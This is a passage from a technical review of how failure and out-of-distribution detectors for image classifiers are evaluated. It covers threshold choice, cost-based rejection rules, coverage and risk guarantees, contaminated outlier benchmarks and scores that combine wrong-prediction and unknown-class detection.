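| SNGP, LSUN | 99.09% | 16.1% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 4.1 |
| SNGP, SVHN | 99.06% | 18.3% | 5.0% | 0.8% | 4.2 |
| ODIN, LSUN | 97.89% | 35.2% | 11.4% | 1.9% | 9.5 |
| SNGP, Tiny ImageNet | 97.38% | 26.4% | 14.1% | 3.2% | 10.9 |
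| ODIN, SVHN | 89.90% | 40.4% | 50.9% | 17.0% | 33.9 |

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues observe that the results fluctuate more on datasets with a higher AUTC. This holds for the worst case of each detector, but across all six detector-dataset pairs, AUROC ranks the changes in results correctly and AUTC does not. For example, ODIN on Tiny ImageNet has twice the AUTC of SNGP on LSUN but a slightly smaller change. Six pairs from two detectors are too few to settle which metric better predicts how much a threshold matters, but they give no reason to prefer AUTC.

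Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also recommend choosing one threshold, from familiar images or from separate practice outliers, and using it on every test set. Researchers often set a separate threshold for each outlier dataset, which assumes that they know which outliers they will encounter. In the table, ODIN missed 18.5 percent of the outliers and flagged 18.5 percent of familiar images with a threshold tailored to SVHN, but it missed half the outliers with a threshold set on familiar images alone.

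### How costs fix the threshold

Chow's rule accepts the most probable class when its probability p reaches a fixed constant, and costs determine the constant. Suppose an accepted error costs C_e, a rejection costs C_r and an accepted right prediction costs nothing. Accepting then costs (1 − p) × C_e on average, and rejecting costs C_r. Accepting is at least as cheap when

p ≥ 1 − C_r / C_e.

If an accepted error is as bad as 10 referrals, the system should accept predictions that have at least a 90 percent probability of being correct. If it is as bad as 50, the threshold rises to 98 percent. The person who receives the referral may also make mistakes. If C_r is the loss from the referral itself, C_e is the loss from an error, and the person errs on a share h of referred images, the expected loss per referral is C_r + h × C_e, and the threshold falls to 1 − C_r / C_e − h. With h at 3 percent,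 the 98 percent threshold falls to 95 percent.

The rule needs true probabilities, but a developer can do without them by trying many thresholds on labelled images and choosing the cheapest one. The cost per image is

C_e × generalized risk + C_r × (1 − coverage).

The test results in *ShiftGuard* show how costs affect this choice. Its CIFAR-10 classifier made 708 errors on 10,000 images. One confidence score was the entropy of its softmax probabilities. Another was a fusion score that combined the largest probability, the entropy and a distance measured in the network's features. These are the numbers of accepted errors:

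| Coverage | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 8 | 43 | 98 | 281 | 708 |
| Fusion score | 34 | 111 | 171 | 286 | 708 |

With each referral costing 1, the cheapest of these five coverage levels for each score is:

| Cost of an accepted error | Entropy, cheapest coverage | Entropy, total cost | Fusion, cheapest coverage | Fusion, total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
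| 5 | 90% | 2,405 | 90% | 2,430 |
| 10 | 80% | 2,980 | 80% | 3,710 |
| 50 | 70% | 5,150 | 50% | 6,700 |

The fusion score's AURC is 58 percent higher (0.0136 against 0.0086). The difference in cost is 1 percent for a user to whom an error costs as much as five referrals, and 30 percent for a user to whom it costs as much as 50. These costs only illustrate the calculation, because the coverage was picked using the test labels. Picking the coverage for real use would need separate data.

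### Fixing the coverage or the risk

Many organisations that cannot put a price on a missed melanoma can still state a limit. Jaeger and colleagues give two examples, "filter only 20% of cases" and filtering so that at most 5 percent errors remain. The first suits a clinic whose dermatologists can see a fixed number of referrals, and calls for reporting selective risk at a fixed coverage. In *ShiftGuard*, selective risk at 80 percent coverage was 1.2 percent for entropy and 2.1 percent for the fusion score. The second suits a system with a safety requirement, and calls for reporting coverage at a fixed selective risk.

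Both metrics are easy to compute with a threshold set on the test set, which a deployed system cannot do. For example, a researcher who reports the risk at 80 percent coverage usually ranks the test images and accepts the top 80 percent. A clinic sees patients one at a time, so it has to use a threshold from earlier data. Its coverage can then differ from 80 percent, and the difference can be large on unusual images.

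Coverage at a fixed risk has the additional problem that the estimated risk may be too low by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 procedure deals with this by replacing the observed error rate with an upper bound. Suppose a candidate threshold accepts m labelled images, of which k are wrong. The bound U is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have only a small probability δ:

P(at most k errors among m images, if the error rate is U) = δ.

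For k = 0, this gives U = 1 − δ^(1/m). With δ at 5 percent, 59 accepted images without an error are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is at most 5 percent. This holds for one threshold fixed in advance. If a developer tries many thresholds and keeps the best one, it is more likely to look good by chance, so the developer must divide δ among the thresholds tried. Geifman and El-Yaniv limit that number with a binary search over the ranked images, which takes about 13 steps for 5,000 images.

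### Certified coverage with few labelled images

*ShiftGuard* measured how much coverage such a bound allows when labels are scarce. It compared five confidence scores at 21 thresholds each, with 250, 500 or 1,000 labelled calibration images. That makes 315 combinations, so each bound used δ = 0.05/315, or 0.016 percent. For each score, the procedure chose the threshold that accepted the most calibration images while keeping the bound within the target. If none did, the system rejected everything. With a 5 percent target, the coverage on the 10,000 test images was:

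| Score | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Fusion score | None | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Feature distance alone | None | None | 62.0% |

The failures with 250 images follow from the formula. At this δ, a threshold can meet the 5 percent target only if the score's 171 highest-ranked images (68 percent) include no errors, or its 220 highest-ranked (88 percent) include at most one. On the test set, about 2 percent of the predictions in feature distance's top 70 percent were wrong, so 171 images without an error were very unlikely.

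Entropy's result also depended partly on luck. To certify 70.8 percent coverage, it must have had no errors among the calibration images it accepted. Its test results imply about one such error in a typical sample of 250, so roughly two samples in three would have contained at least one, and entropy would probably have failed on those too. The three calibration sets are also not independent trials, because the 250 images are included in the 500 and the 500 in the 1,000.

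With 1,000 images, the entropy threshold performed similarly on the calibration and test images, accepting 84.6 and 84.8 percent of them with error rates of 1.8 and 2.1 percent. A looser entropy threshold would also have met the 5 percent error target, accepting 94.0 percent of test images with a 4.5 percent error rate. Requiring confidence in advance that the threshold would meet the target therefore reduced coverage by about nine points. Testing fewer combinations would reduce this loss.

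The study used a single network trained once on one dataset, so its ranking of the scores may not hold elsewhere. It included no tests on shifted images, and its guarantee covers only images from the same source as the calibration set.

### When the images change

Jaeger and colleagues tested whether Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee holds when the test images come from a different distribution than the validation set. They used ConfidNet as the confidence score on CIFAR-100, set a target risk of 15 percent and chose thresholds on the validation set for several values of δ. On test images from the same distribution, the error rate stayed below the target or exceeded it by a negligible amount. As they corrupted the images more strongly, the guarantees began to fail, starting with the largest δ. A smaller δ gives a stricter threshold, and the extra slack can compensate for a mild shift. But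 nobody can calculate how much slack an unknown shift will need, and Jaeger and colleagues call guarantees under such shifts an open problem.

A guarantee can fail even if the confidence score separates right predictions from wrong ones as well as before. The skin-lesion ensemble of Koole and colleagues accepted 84 percent of right predictions and 27 percent of wrong ones. Suppose a new camera raises the ensemble's overall error rate from 7.4 to 20 percent while both acceptance rates stay the same. The failure AUROC could also stay the same, but the selective risk would rise from 2.5 to 7.4 percent and coverage would fall from 80 to 73 percent.

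If developers can guess what kind of change to expect, they might include examples when they choose the threshold. Dang and colleagues tested whether this helps. They combined three image datasets, two network designs and four confidence scores into 24 monitors, and exposed each to nine threats, which were new classes, covariate shifts and adversarial attacks. The monitors had to reject wrong predictions. For each of the 216 pairs of monitor and threat, they chose a threshold on four different sets of labelled images:

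- familiar images only,
- familiar images and examples of the threat to come,
- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats,
- familiar images and examples of all nine.

They then tested every threshold on new familiar images mixed with new examples of the threat.

Results were best when the developer knew the threat. Examples of the other eight threats were a poor substitute, and once a developer included them, adding examples of the right threat made no significant difference. Dang and colleagues suggest that a broad mixture of threats spreads out the scores of both right and wrong predictions, which misplaces the threshold for any particular threat. When the threat is unknown, they recommend using only familiar images. Many earlier evaluations chose settings on part of the test threat, or used metrics that need no threshold, so their results may overstate how well a system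 would handle unexpected threats.

They also compared rules for choosing the threshold. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, depends on base rates. The outlier detector with 80 percent recall has an F1 of 0.24 when outliers are 1 percent of images and 0.86 when they are half. Maximising F1 can produce a useless system that rejects every image. If 90 percent of the labelled predictions are wrong, rejecting everything gives a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. In 116 of 864 experiments, the threshold with the best F1 rejected every test image.

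Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first repeats examples from the smaller group until the groups are similar in size, then maximises F1. The second maximises the g-mean, √(recall × specificity), where specificity is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts. The g-mean does not depend on base rates, and is 0.87 for the outlier detector in both cases. Maximising balanced F1 caught more errors but also caused more false alarms than maximising the g-mean.

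The common threshold that accepts 95 percent of correct predictions scored lower than the g-mean rule on both F1 and g-mean because it let through more errors, though it also raised fewer false alarms. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm, and neither F1 nor g-mean accounts for this. The study reports statistical tests but not the size of the differences, so it does not show how many more errors a developer would miss by choosing one rule over another.

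A developer may have little choice but to set the threshold on familiar images and watch for changes. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that flags blurred or noisy camera images. They set its threshold on clean images to give a chosen false-alarm rate and keep it fixed, but warn that a change of camera may require setting it again.

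### The case for metrics without a threshold

A researcher who develops a confidence score does not know what share of images its users will be able to review. One hospital may have staff to review a third of its images and another only a twentieth. A result at one threshold would be relevant to few users, and the researcher could pick the threshold that favours the new method. A metric that covers all thresholds avoids that choice.

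A metric that covers all thresholds also uses more of the data than one computed at a single threshold, such as FPR95. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compared 20 confidence scores in 48 settings. In each setting, it identified a top group of scores that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best. This group had 4.1 members on average under FPR95 and 2.5 under the paper's main metrics, AURC and AUGRC. The score with the best AUGRC was in the FPR95 top group in 83 percent of settings. The paper concludes that using a single threshold mostly produces more ties rather than different winners. Similarly, in *OOD-RL-Bench*, the same detector was best on both AUROC and FPR95 for eight of nine kinds of anomaly.

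The agreement has exceptions. When *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* combined failure AUROC with FPR95, the resulting top groups shared only 14 to 26 percent of their members with the AUGRC groups for networks trained with Deep Gamblers, and 63 to 73 percent for ConfidNet's networks. Because the FPR95 threshold is set on the test data, agreement with FPR95 does not show that a threshold chosen before testing would have worked.

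Humblot-Renaux and colleagues accept summary metrics but want a result at a fixed threshold beside them. Jaeger and colleagues, who recommended AURC, likewise say that some uses call for a limited range of coverage or a single operating point. The appropriate metric depends on what the reader already knows:

| Situation | Suitable metric |
|---|---|
| Comparing scores on one frozen classifier, with no particular use in mind | Failure AUROC |
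| Comparing whole systems, with no particular use in mind | AUGRC, or AURC if the error rate at low coverage matters most |
| Reviewers can handle a fixed share of images | Selective risk at that coverage |
| A safety rule limits accepted errors | Coverage at that risk, with an upper bound on the risk |
| The costs of errors and referrals are known | Average cost per image |
| Planning the reviewers' work | Number of flags and their precision at the expected base rate |
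| Deciding whether to deploy a system | Coverage and selective risk on new data, at a threshold chosen beforehand |

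## Which images a detector is tested on

A failure detector can do well on familiar images and badly on images from a new scanner, so its measured performance depends on the test images. Jaeger and colleagues argue that each of four research fields tests only some of the ways a classifier can fail, and that all four largely leave out covariate shifts, such as a change of scanner.

Other researchers had already built collections of corrupted photographs, unseen animal breeds and pictures from new hospitals to test whether classifiers stay accurate. But Jaeger and colleagues cite only three studies that had used such shifts in the data to test confidence scores, one of them on question answering. They also object to using "near" for new classes that resemble the known ones, because a blurred picture of a known class is even nearer.

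Their own benchmark covers more kinds of shift. It applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths to the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images, and adds unseen subclasses and images from other wildlife cameras and another hospital. Only CIFAR-100 is tested under every kind of shift. The hospital images, for example, have no new-class test.

### How far the gap has closed

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark with two settings. In the standard setting, a detector has to separate familiar images from images of new classes. The full-spectrum setting adds images of known classes under covariate shift: corrupted photographs, drawings and other images in a different style, and photographs newly collected by other researchers. The detector should accept all of these added images.

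Most detectors did much worse in the full-spectrum setting because they tended to flag changed images of known classes as outliers. On ImageNet-1K, with new classes similar to the known ones, most lost more than ten points of outlier AUROC, and the softmax baseline fell from 76.0 to 60.8 percent.

The full-spectrum setting adds the missing images but keeps the outlier label. The standard network classified only 54.4 percent of the known-class images correctly, so a detector gets credit for accepting the other 45.6 percent, all of which would be silent failures. Zhang and colleagues defend the label by arguing that a person who sorts dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog unknown. They also argue that flagging the blurred dog wastes the classifier's ability to cope with blur, but this holds only for images that the classifier gets right.

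Some recent papers still test only on new classes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenOOD's near and far new classes for its main comparison. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests CIFAR classifiers on house numbers, textures and four sets of scenes, all far from CIFAR's objects. Zhang and colleagues exclude one of these sets, LSUN-Resize, because resizing left obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. By contrast, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists a covariate-shift set, ImageNet-A, among its datasets. These papers are examples and don't show how common either practice is.

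### Why near and far tests have different winners

Zhang and colleagues measured these outlier AUROCs for one network trained on ImageNet-1K:

| Detector | How it works | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | Uses the largest class probability | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| KNN | Measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | Combines the class scores with a measure of how unusual the features are | 72.1% | 92.7% |
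| ASH | Removes many feature values before scoring | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH won both tests here, but KNN and ViM beat the softmax baseline on far classes and lost to it on near ones. A far image often differs from the training data in several ways. A close-up of fabric, for example, has different colours, textures and composition from a photograph of a dog, and any of these can make its features unusual. A near image may differ only in showing an object the classifier was not trained to recognise. A detector that reacts to unusual features therefore gains most on far images, and it can lose to the baseline on near ones because some images of the trained classes also have unusual features.

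Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to separate the effect of a new class from the effect of a new style. They built a set of new-class photographs from the same source as ImageNet-1K and compared it with OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from a different source. On OpenImage-O, averaged over 13 networks, ViM beat the softmax baseline by 4.3 points and a version of ASH beat it by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM did not beat the baseline, ASH was 0.3 points behind it, and no detector beat it by more than a point.

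The two sets also contain different classes, so this comparison alone does not prove that style is the cause. A second experiment by Yang and colleagues controlled for how far each image lay from its nearest training image, as measured by a separate network. At similar distances, ViM and two other detectors flagged known classes in an unusual style more easily than new classes in an ordinary style. Zooming in on one picture of an ostrich left the classifier 98 percent confident of the right answer, but ViM went from rating the picture as more familiar than 99 percent of the new-class images to rating it as more familiar than only 62 percent.

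The labels "near" and "far" mean different things on different datasets. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues group the test sets by content. That grouping is ambiguous for ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand varied classes, so there they call a test set near if detectors do badly on it, which makes near tests harder by definition.

Far tests can also rank the same methods differently. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, Jaeger and colleagues compared the softmax baseline with the maximum logit, which is the largest raw class output. The maximum logit had a slightly worse AURC on house numbers (0.544 against 0.533) and a much better one on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs (0.270 against 0.321). The Tiny ImageNet images came already resized from the code for ODIN, and Zhang and colleagues exclude that version because of its artefacts. These artefacts may explain part of the maximum logit's advantage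 on Tiny ImageNet.

### Known classes among the outliers

Some images in outlier test sets are not outliers. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of twelve sets that researchers use as outliers for ImageNet-1K. They looked for objects from any of the thousand known classes and left unclear images out of the count. These are some of the results:

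| Test set | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from the class labels. Places includes "hayfield", for example, while "hay" is a known class. In other cases the label is new but the picture contains a known object, such as a zebra among the "striped" textures or a plate beside a table knife.

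Contamination can penalise the better classifier. One outlier image showed a flying fox with oranges in the background. A strong network recognised the oranges and was confident enough to accept the image, which counted as a mistake. A weaker network mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey but rejected the image because its confidence was low, which counted as a success.

Contamination also limits the best possible result. If a share p of the outliers show known classes, and a perfect detector treats these like any other familiar image, its AUROC is 1 − p/2, which is 0.79 for SSB-hard. OpenOOD puts SSB-hard in its near group for ImageNet-1K, although the version it uses has 980 classes instead of 1,000 and its contamination may differ. Contamination may be one reason detectors do badly on SSB-hard, and hence why it counts as near.

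Cleaning a test set can also change how detectors compare. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their sample of Species, the share of outliers accepted fell by 25.6 percentage points for the softmax baseline and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a clean set, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 new classes. They checked every image themselves, using a network's five best guesses as a reminder of the known classes, and left out doubtful cases. ImageNet-OOD is larger, with 31,807 images in 637 classes. To build it, Yang and colleagues removed broader and narrower versions of the known classes. They also removed all organisms, because organism labels overlap in confusing ways ("herbivore" includes cattle). They then spent 20 hours selecting classes by eye and six hours removing mislabelled images. For one person, six hours is about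 0.7 seconds per image, so some known objects probably remain in the backgrounds.

NINCO was checked more strictly, but ImageNet-OOD is closer in style to the training images. More than half of NINCO's classes come from Species, a collection of animals, plants and fungi, whereas ImageNet-OOD leaves out organisms. A result on one set may therefore not hold on the other.

### Tuning on outlier examples

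Many detectors have settings that someone must choose, and some train on example outliers. Zhang and colleagues point to published methods, including ODIN, whose developers trained or tuned on the outliers used for testing. This inflates results and favours methods with many settings, because each setting is another chance to fit the test set. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training and test outliers shared some classes, so a detector could learn to recognise the test classes.

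Version 1.5 uses different outlier classes for training, tuning and testing, but a bias can remain if the images in these sets are similar. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be uncertain about sample outliers. For CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 88.3 percent on near classes, compared with 80.3 for the softmax baseline, and 81.4 percent on far classes, compared with 77.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near result to the similarity between the training outliers and one of the two near test sets. On far classes, several methods that used no training outliers did better than outlier exposure.

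The ranking of FOLD, a detector proposed by Park and colleagues, depends on a setting that controls how strongly it evens out the lengths of the feature vectors before scoring them. Combined with ReAct and with this setting fixed by hand, FOLD had an average AUROC of 87.91 percent over four benchmarks, compared with 86.28 percent for the best earlier detector. When a procedure chose the setting from familiar images alone, the average fell to 86.15 percent, slightly below that of the best earlier detector. The earlier detectors' results came from OpenOOD, which tunes settings on validation outliers, while the automatic version of FOLD was tuned without outliers.

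With a single fixed set of test outliers, the result also depends on which classes happen to be in it. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* proposes dual cross-validation, which rotates the outlier classes. With five folds, it works as follows:

1. Spread the images of each known class over all five folds, in equal proportions.
2. Divide the outliers by class, so that all images of one outlier class are in the same fold.
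3. Train on four folds, including their outliers if the method uses them.
4. Test on the fifth fold, and repeat until each fold has been the test fold once.

With 100 outlier classes, each round makes 80 available for training and uses the other 20 for testing. Ordinary cross-validation would put images of the same outlier class in both the training and test folds.

When classes form a hierarchy, the framework takes outliers from every branch. A detector trained on cocker spaniels and labradors has to flag a husky, which is harder than flagging a bird. The framework also puts every known subclass in every fold, so that a detector doesn't flag a shih tzu just because it never saw one in training. This keeps unseen subclasses from confounding the new-class test, but Jaeger and colleagues want to test detectors on those subclasses.

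The framework's developers checked whether dual cross-validation found the same significant differences between detectors as a reference experiment. The highest agreement score was 9.86 out of 10. This score does not show whether the differences hold for outliers from another source. The rotation covers only new classes, and outliers that all come from one dataset still share its style.

### Removing familiar errors from new-class tests

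The exception that Jaeger and colleagues make for new-class shift works in four steps:

1. Run the classifier on test images of known and new classes.
2. Remove the known-class images that it gets wrong.
3. Count the remaining known-class images as correct and every new-class image as a failure.
4. Rank these images by confidence and calculate the AURC.

On ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues found that the maximum logit had a higher outlier AUROC than the softmax baseline (80.5 against 79.8 percent) but a lower failure AUROC (84.1 against 86.9). The two scores ranked new-class images almost identically. The maximum logit had the higher outlier AUROC because it gave higher confidence to familiar images that the classifier got wrong. The second step removes those images, which takes away this undeserved advantage.

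However, a deployed system does make those errors. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 familiar images right and also receives 200 images of new classes. Two confidence scores rank the images as follows, from most to least confident:

- Score P: 700 right predictions, 20 new-class images, the other 100 right predictions, then the remaining 180 new-class images and all 200 familiar errors.
- Score Q: all 1,000 familiar images with the errors scattered at random among them, then the 200 new-class images.

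| | Score P | Score Q |
|---|---|---|
| AURC with familiar errors removed | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| AURC with familiar errors included | 0.065 | 0.212 |
| Errors among the 800 most confident predictions | 20 | 160 |

The protocol ranks Q first, although Q lets through eight times as many errors when the system accepts 800 images. Jaeger and colleagues also report results on familiar images alone, where Q would do no better than chance. Reading both results would reveal the problem, but a deployed system has to handle both kinds of failure with the same threshold.

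The AURC from this protocol also depends heavily on the number of new-class images. For CIFAR-10, the test included about 8,500 correctly classified images, with 10,000 CIFAR-100 images as the near classes and 26,032 house numbers as a far class. Even a perfect ranking would therefore have an AURC of 0.183 on the near test and 0.409 on the far one. The softmax baseline had 0.226 and 0.429. Its AURC was almost twice as high on the far test, although its ranking was closer to perfect there, with a gap of 0.020 compared with 0.043 on the near test. AURCs from this protocol can be used to compare confidence scores on one test, but not to judge which shift is harder to detect.

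### Choosing shifts from the intended use

No benchmark can contain every shift. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that no one can draw a random sample of everything a classifier might encounter, so they chose NINCO's classes by judgement. A team that knows where its system will run can choose test images more specific to that setting.

For a medical classifier, an obvious choice is a hospital or scanner that is absent from the training data. Jaeger and colleagues included such a test with CAMELYON-17, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. These are some of the AURCs, multiplied by 1,000:

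| Classifier and confidence score | Familiar hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, softmax baseline | 10.1 | 143 |
| Convolutional network, Deep Gamblers | 4.08 | 218 |
| Vision transformer, softmax baseline | 0.09 | 62.5 |
| Vision transformer, Monte Carlo dropout | 0.05 | 304 |

For both kinds of network, the score that did better at familiar hospitals did worse at the new one, so a buyer who saw only the results from familiar hospitals would have chosen the wrong system for a new hospital. A single training run could also mislead, because results for the convolutional network varied so much between runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten.

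A hospital could hold out whole sites and scanners in this way, and use diseases missing from the classifier's list as its new classes. It could also add simple checks for equipment faults. Bitterwolf and colleagues made synthetic images for such checks, some of which imitate the output of a failing camera. Many detectors did poorly on them, including methods that did well on natural photographs.

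Tests chosen for one use cover only the changes the team foresees, and one held-out hospital represents only one such change. Such tests also make it harder to compare results between papers. A researcher who develops a general method does not know where others will use it, so they still need a broad public benchmark.

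## Scoring wrong predictions and unknown classes together

A skin-lesion classifier in a clinic receives images of ambiguous moles and of diseases outside its classes, and nobody separates them before the confidence score ranks them. Selective classification with out-of-distribution (OOD) data tests this situation. It counts a prediction as an error if the classifier picks the wrong class for an image from a known class, or if the image belongs to none of its classes. A good confidence score ranks correct predictions above both kinds of error.

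### Why a score can be good at one task and poor at the other

Many outlier detectors use a network's raw outputs instead of its softmax probabilities. The energy score, for example, is log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), which is high when any class has a high raw output. Suppose a network knows cats, dogs and horses:

| Image | Raw outputs | Softmax baseline | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 10, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
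| Could be a cat or a dog | 10, 10, 0 | 0.50 | 10.7 |
| Unknown object, slightly like a cat | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 2.2 |

The classifier will often be wrong on images like the ambiguous animal. The softmax baseline ranks that image last, but it gives the unknown object a fairly high score. Energy ranks the unknown object last but scores the ambiguous animal above the clear cat.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured this trade-off. They trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes, and it misclassified 19 percent of familiar test images. For each score, they set the threshold to accept 95 percent of right predictions. The outlier column is an average over nine outlier sets, and the last row is their own method, SIRC:

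| Score | Wrong predictions on familiar images accepted | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| SIRC (entropy and residual) | 54.0% | 30.1% |

Their explanation is that training makes a network approximate the probability of each class, so the softmax output is the natural measure of whether a prediction on a familiar image is correct. Scores that differ from the softmax output lose some of that information. On the iNaturalist outliers, the energy score was no better than the softmax baseline at separating outliers from correct predictions. It did better at ordinary outlier detection only because it gave higher confidence to wrong predictions on familiar images.

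### Counting both as errors

Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, built tests that contain both kinds of failure. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 families of five, such as flowers. They trained classifiers on two classes from each family and used the other three as near outliers. The far outliers were house numbers, textures, scenes and random noise. They counted both wrong predictions and outliers as errors when calculating AURC.

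A deep ensemble did best, with an AURC of 0.732 compared with 0.773 for the softmax baseline, partly because the ensemble was more accurate. ODIN did worse than the baseline, at 0.802. The result for OpenMax, which estimates the probability that an image belongs to an unknown class, is harder to interpret. On familiar images alone, its AURC was more than twice the baseline's (0.163 against 0.075), but its combined AURC was slightly better (0.769 against 0.773).

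This is because the combined result mostly measures outlier detection. The test had 4,000 familiar images and 29,640 outliers, so the baseline's wrong predictions on familiar images made up only 3 percent of all test images. Right predictions made up about 9 percent, so even a perfect ranking would have had an AURC of about 0.70.

Xia and Bouganis make the mixture and the costs explicit. Let W be the number of accepted wrong predictions on familiar images, U the number of accepted outliers and A the number of all accepted images. Their risk is

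risk = (β × W + (1 − β) × U) / A,

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the relative cost of the two errors. A second parameter, α, is the share of familiar images in the stream. They point out that users can choose β but have no control over α, and probably know little about it. In their experiments, the softmax baseline was best when α or β was close to 1. Other scores overtook it as outliers became more common or more costly. For outliers that resembled the known classes, however, energy and ViM never did.

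### Combining two scores into one

SIRC, short for Softmax Information Retaining Combination, adjusts a softmax-based score S₁ with a score S₂ that is low for outliers:

C = −(S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b × (S₂ − a))).

S₁ is the softmax baseline or the negative entropy, and S₁ᵐᵃˣ is its highest possible value. S₂ can be the size of the feature vector or the negative of the residual, which is the part of the feature vector outside the directions in which familiar images mainly vary. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average S₂ of familiar images, and b to 1 divided by the standard deviation. This requires no outliers.

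When S₂ is near its average, the second factor is close to 1, so C depends almost entirely on the softmax score. For a prediction with a softmax score of 0.9 and an average S₂, C is −0.1 × 1.05, or about −0.1. If S₂ is instead six standard deviations below average, C is −0.1 × 21, or −2.1. That is lower than the C of about −0.5 for a familiar image with a softmax score of 0.5.

This design limits the damage from a bad S₂. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual was worse than chance at detecting outliers. ViM, which adds the residual to energy, accepted 44.6 percent of the frames, compared with 14.2 percent for energy alone. SIRC accepted 18.1 percent, compared with 17.6 percent for entropy alone.

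SIRC's formula came from intuition about how such scores behave. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, instead derived the best possible rule. Let p(x) be the true probability of the most likely known class, and let r(x) be how probable the image is among outliers divided by how probable it is among familiar images. The best rule rejects x when

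(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p(x)) + c_out × r(x) > c_in.

Here c_in is the penalty for rejecting a familiar image, c_out is the penalty for accepting an outlier, and 1 − c_in − c_out is the penalty for accepting a wrong prediction on a familiar image. If c_out is 0, the rule becomes Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, the rule depends only on r(x) and detects only outliers.

The best rule adds its two terms, whereas SIRC multiplies. Suppose c_in is 0.1 and c_out is 0.3, and an image has p = 1 and r = 0.5. The left side is 0.15, so the best rule rejects the image. SIRC gives the same image its highest possible score, because S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁ is zero, which makes the product zero however unusual the features are.

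The rule also explains how the softmax baseline can fail on unknown classes. Suppose an image has a 90 percent probability of being a fox, 9 percent of being a cat and 1 percent of being a dog. A perfect classifier of cats and dogs considers only the last two, so it gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. For a second image, with a 60 percent probability of being a cat and 40 percent of being a dog, it gives "cat" only 0.6. The baseline therefore accepts the probable fox before the second image.

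Nobody knows p(x) or r(x), so Narasimhan and colleagues replace them with estimates and call their methods plug-in estimators. One version uses existing scores, such as the softmax baseline for p(x) and the residual for r(x). Another learns r(x) from a sample of unlabelled images that contains outliers. They tested the methods on equal numbers of familiar images and outliers, and gave an accepted outlier three times the weight of a wrong prediction on a familiar image. SIRC and the plug-in rule both used the residual in the results that follow. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and house numbers as outliers, the area under the risk curve (lower is better) was 0.318 for the softmax baseline, 0.270 for SIRC and 0.204 for the plug-in rule. With textures as outliers, the order reversed, to 0.350 for the softmax baseline, 0.355 for SIRC and 0.461 for the plug-in rule. The formula is optimal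 only if the estimates are good, and the residual is a poor estimate of r(x) on some outliers.

### Two scores with two thresholds

*From Misclassifications to Outliers*, published in March 2026, keeps the two scores apart. The system accepts a prediction only if an outlier score s_OOD reaches a threshold τ_OOD and a familiar-image score s_ID reaches its own threshold τ_ID. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 familiar images and 500 images of unknown classes, and one pair of thresholds gives these counts:

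| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, right | 700 | 100 |
| Familiar, wrong | 60 | 140 |
| Unknown class | 90 | 410 |

The 700 accepted right predictions are true accepts. The false accepts are the 60 wrong predictions and 90 outliers that the system accepted. The false rejects are all 240 rejected familiar images plus the 60 accepted wrong ones, which therefore count in both groups. That leaves the 410 rejected outliers as true rejects. Precision is the share of accepted images that are true accepts, 700/850, and recall is true accepts as a share of all familiar images, 700/1,000. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

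F1 = 2 × true accepts / (accepted images + familiar images),

which is 1,400/1,850, or 0.76. DS-F1, where DS stands for double scoring, is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds gives. Because recall includes familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, it cannot exceed the accuracy. With 80 percent accuracy, even a perfect detector would have a DS-F1 of only 0.89.

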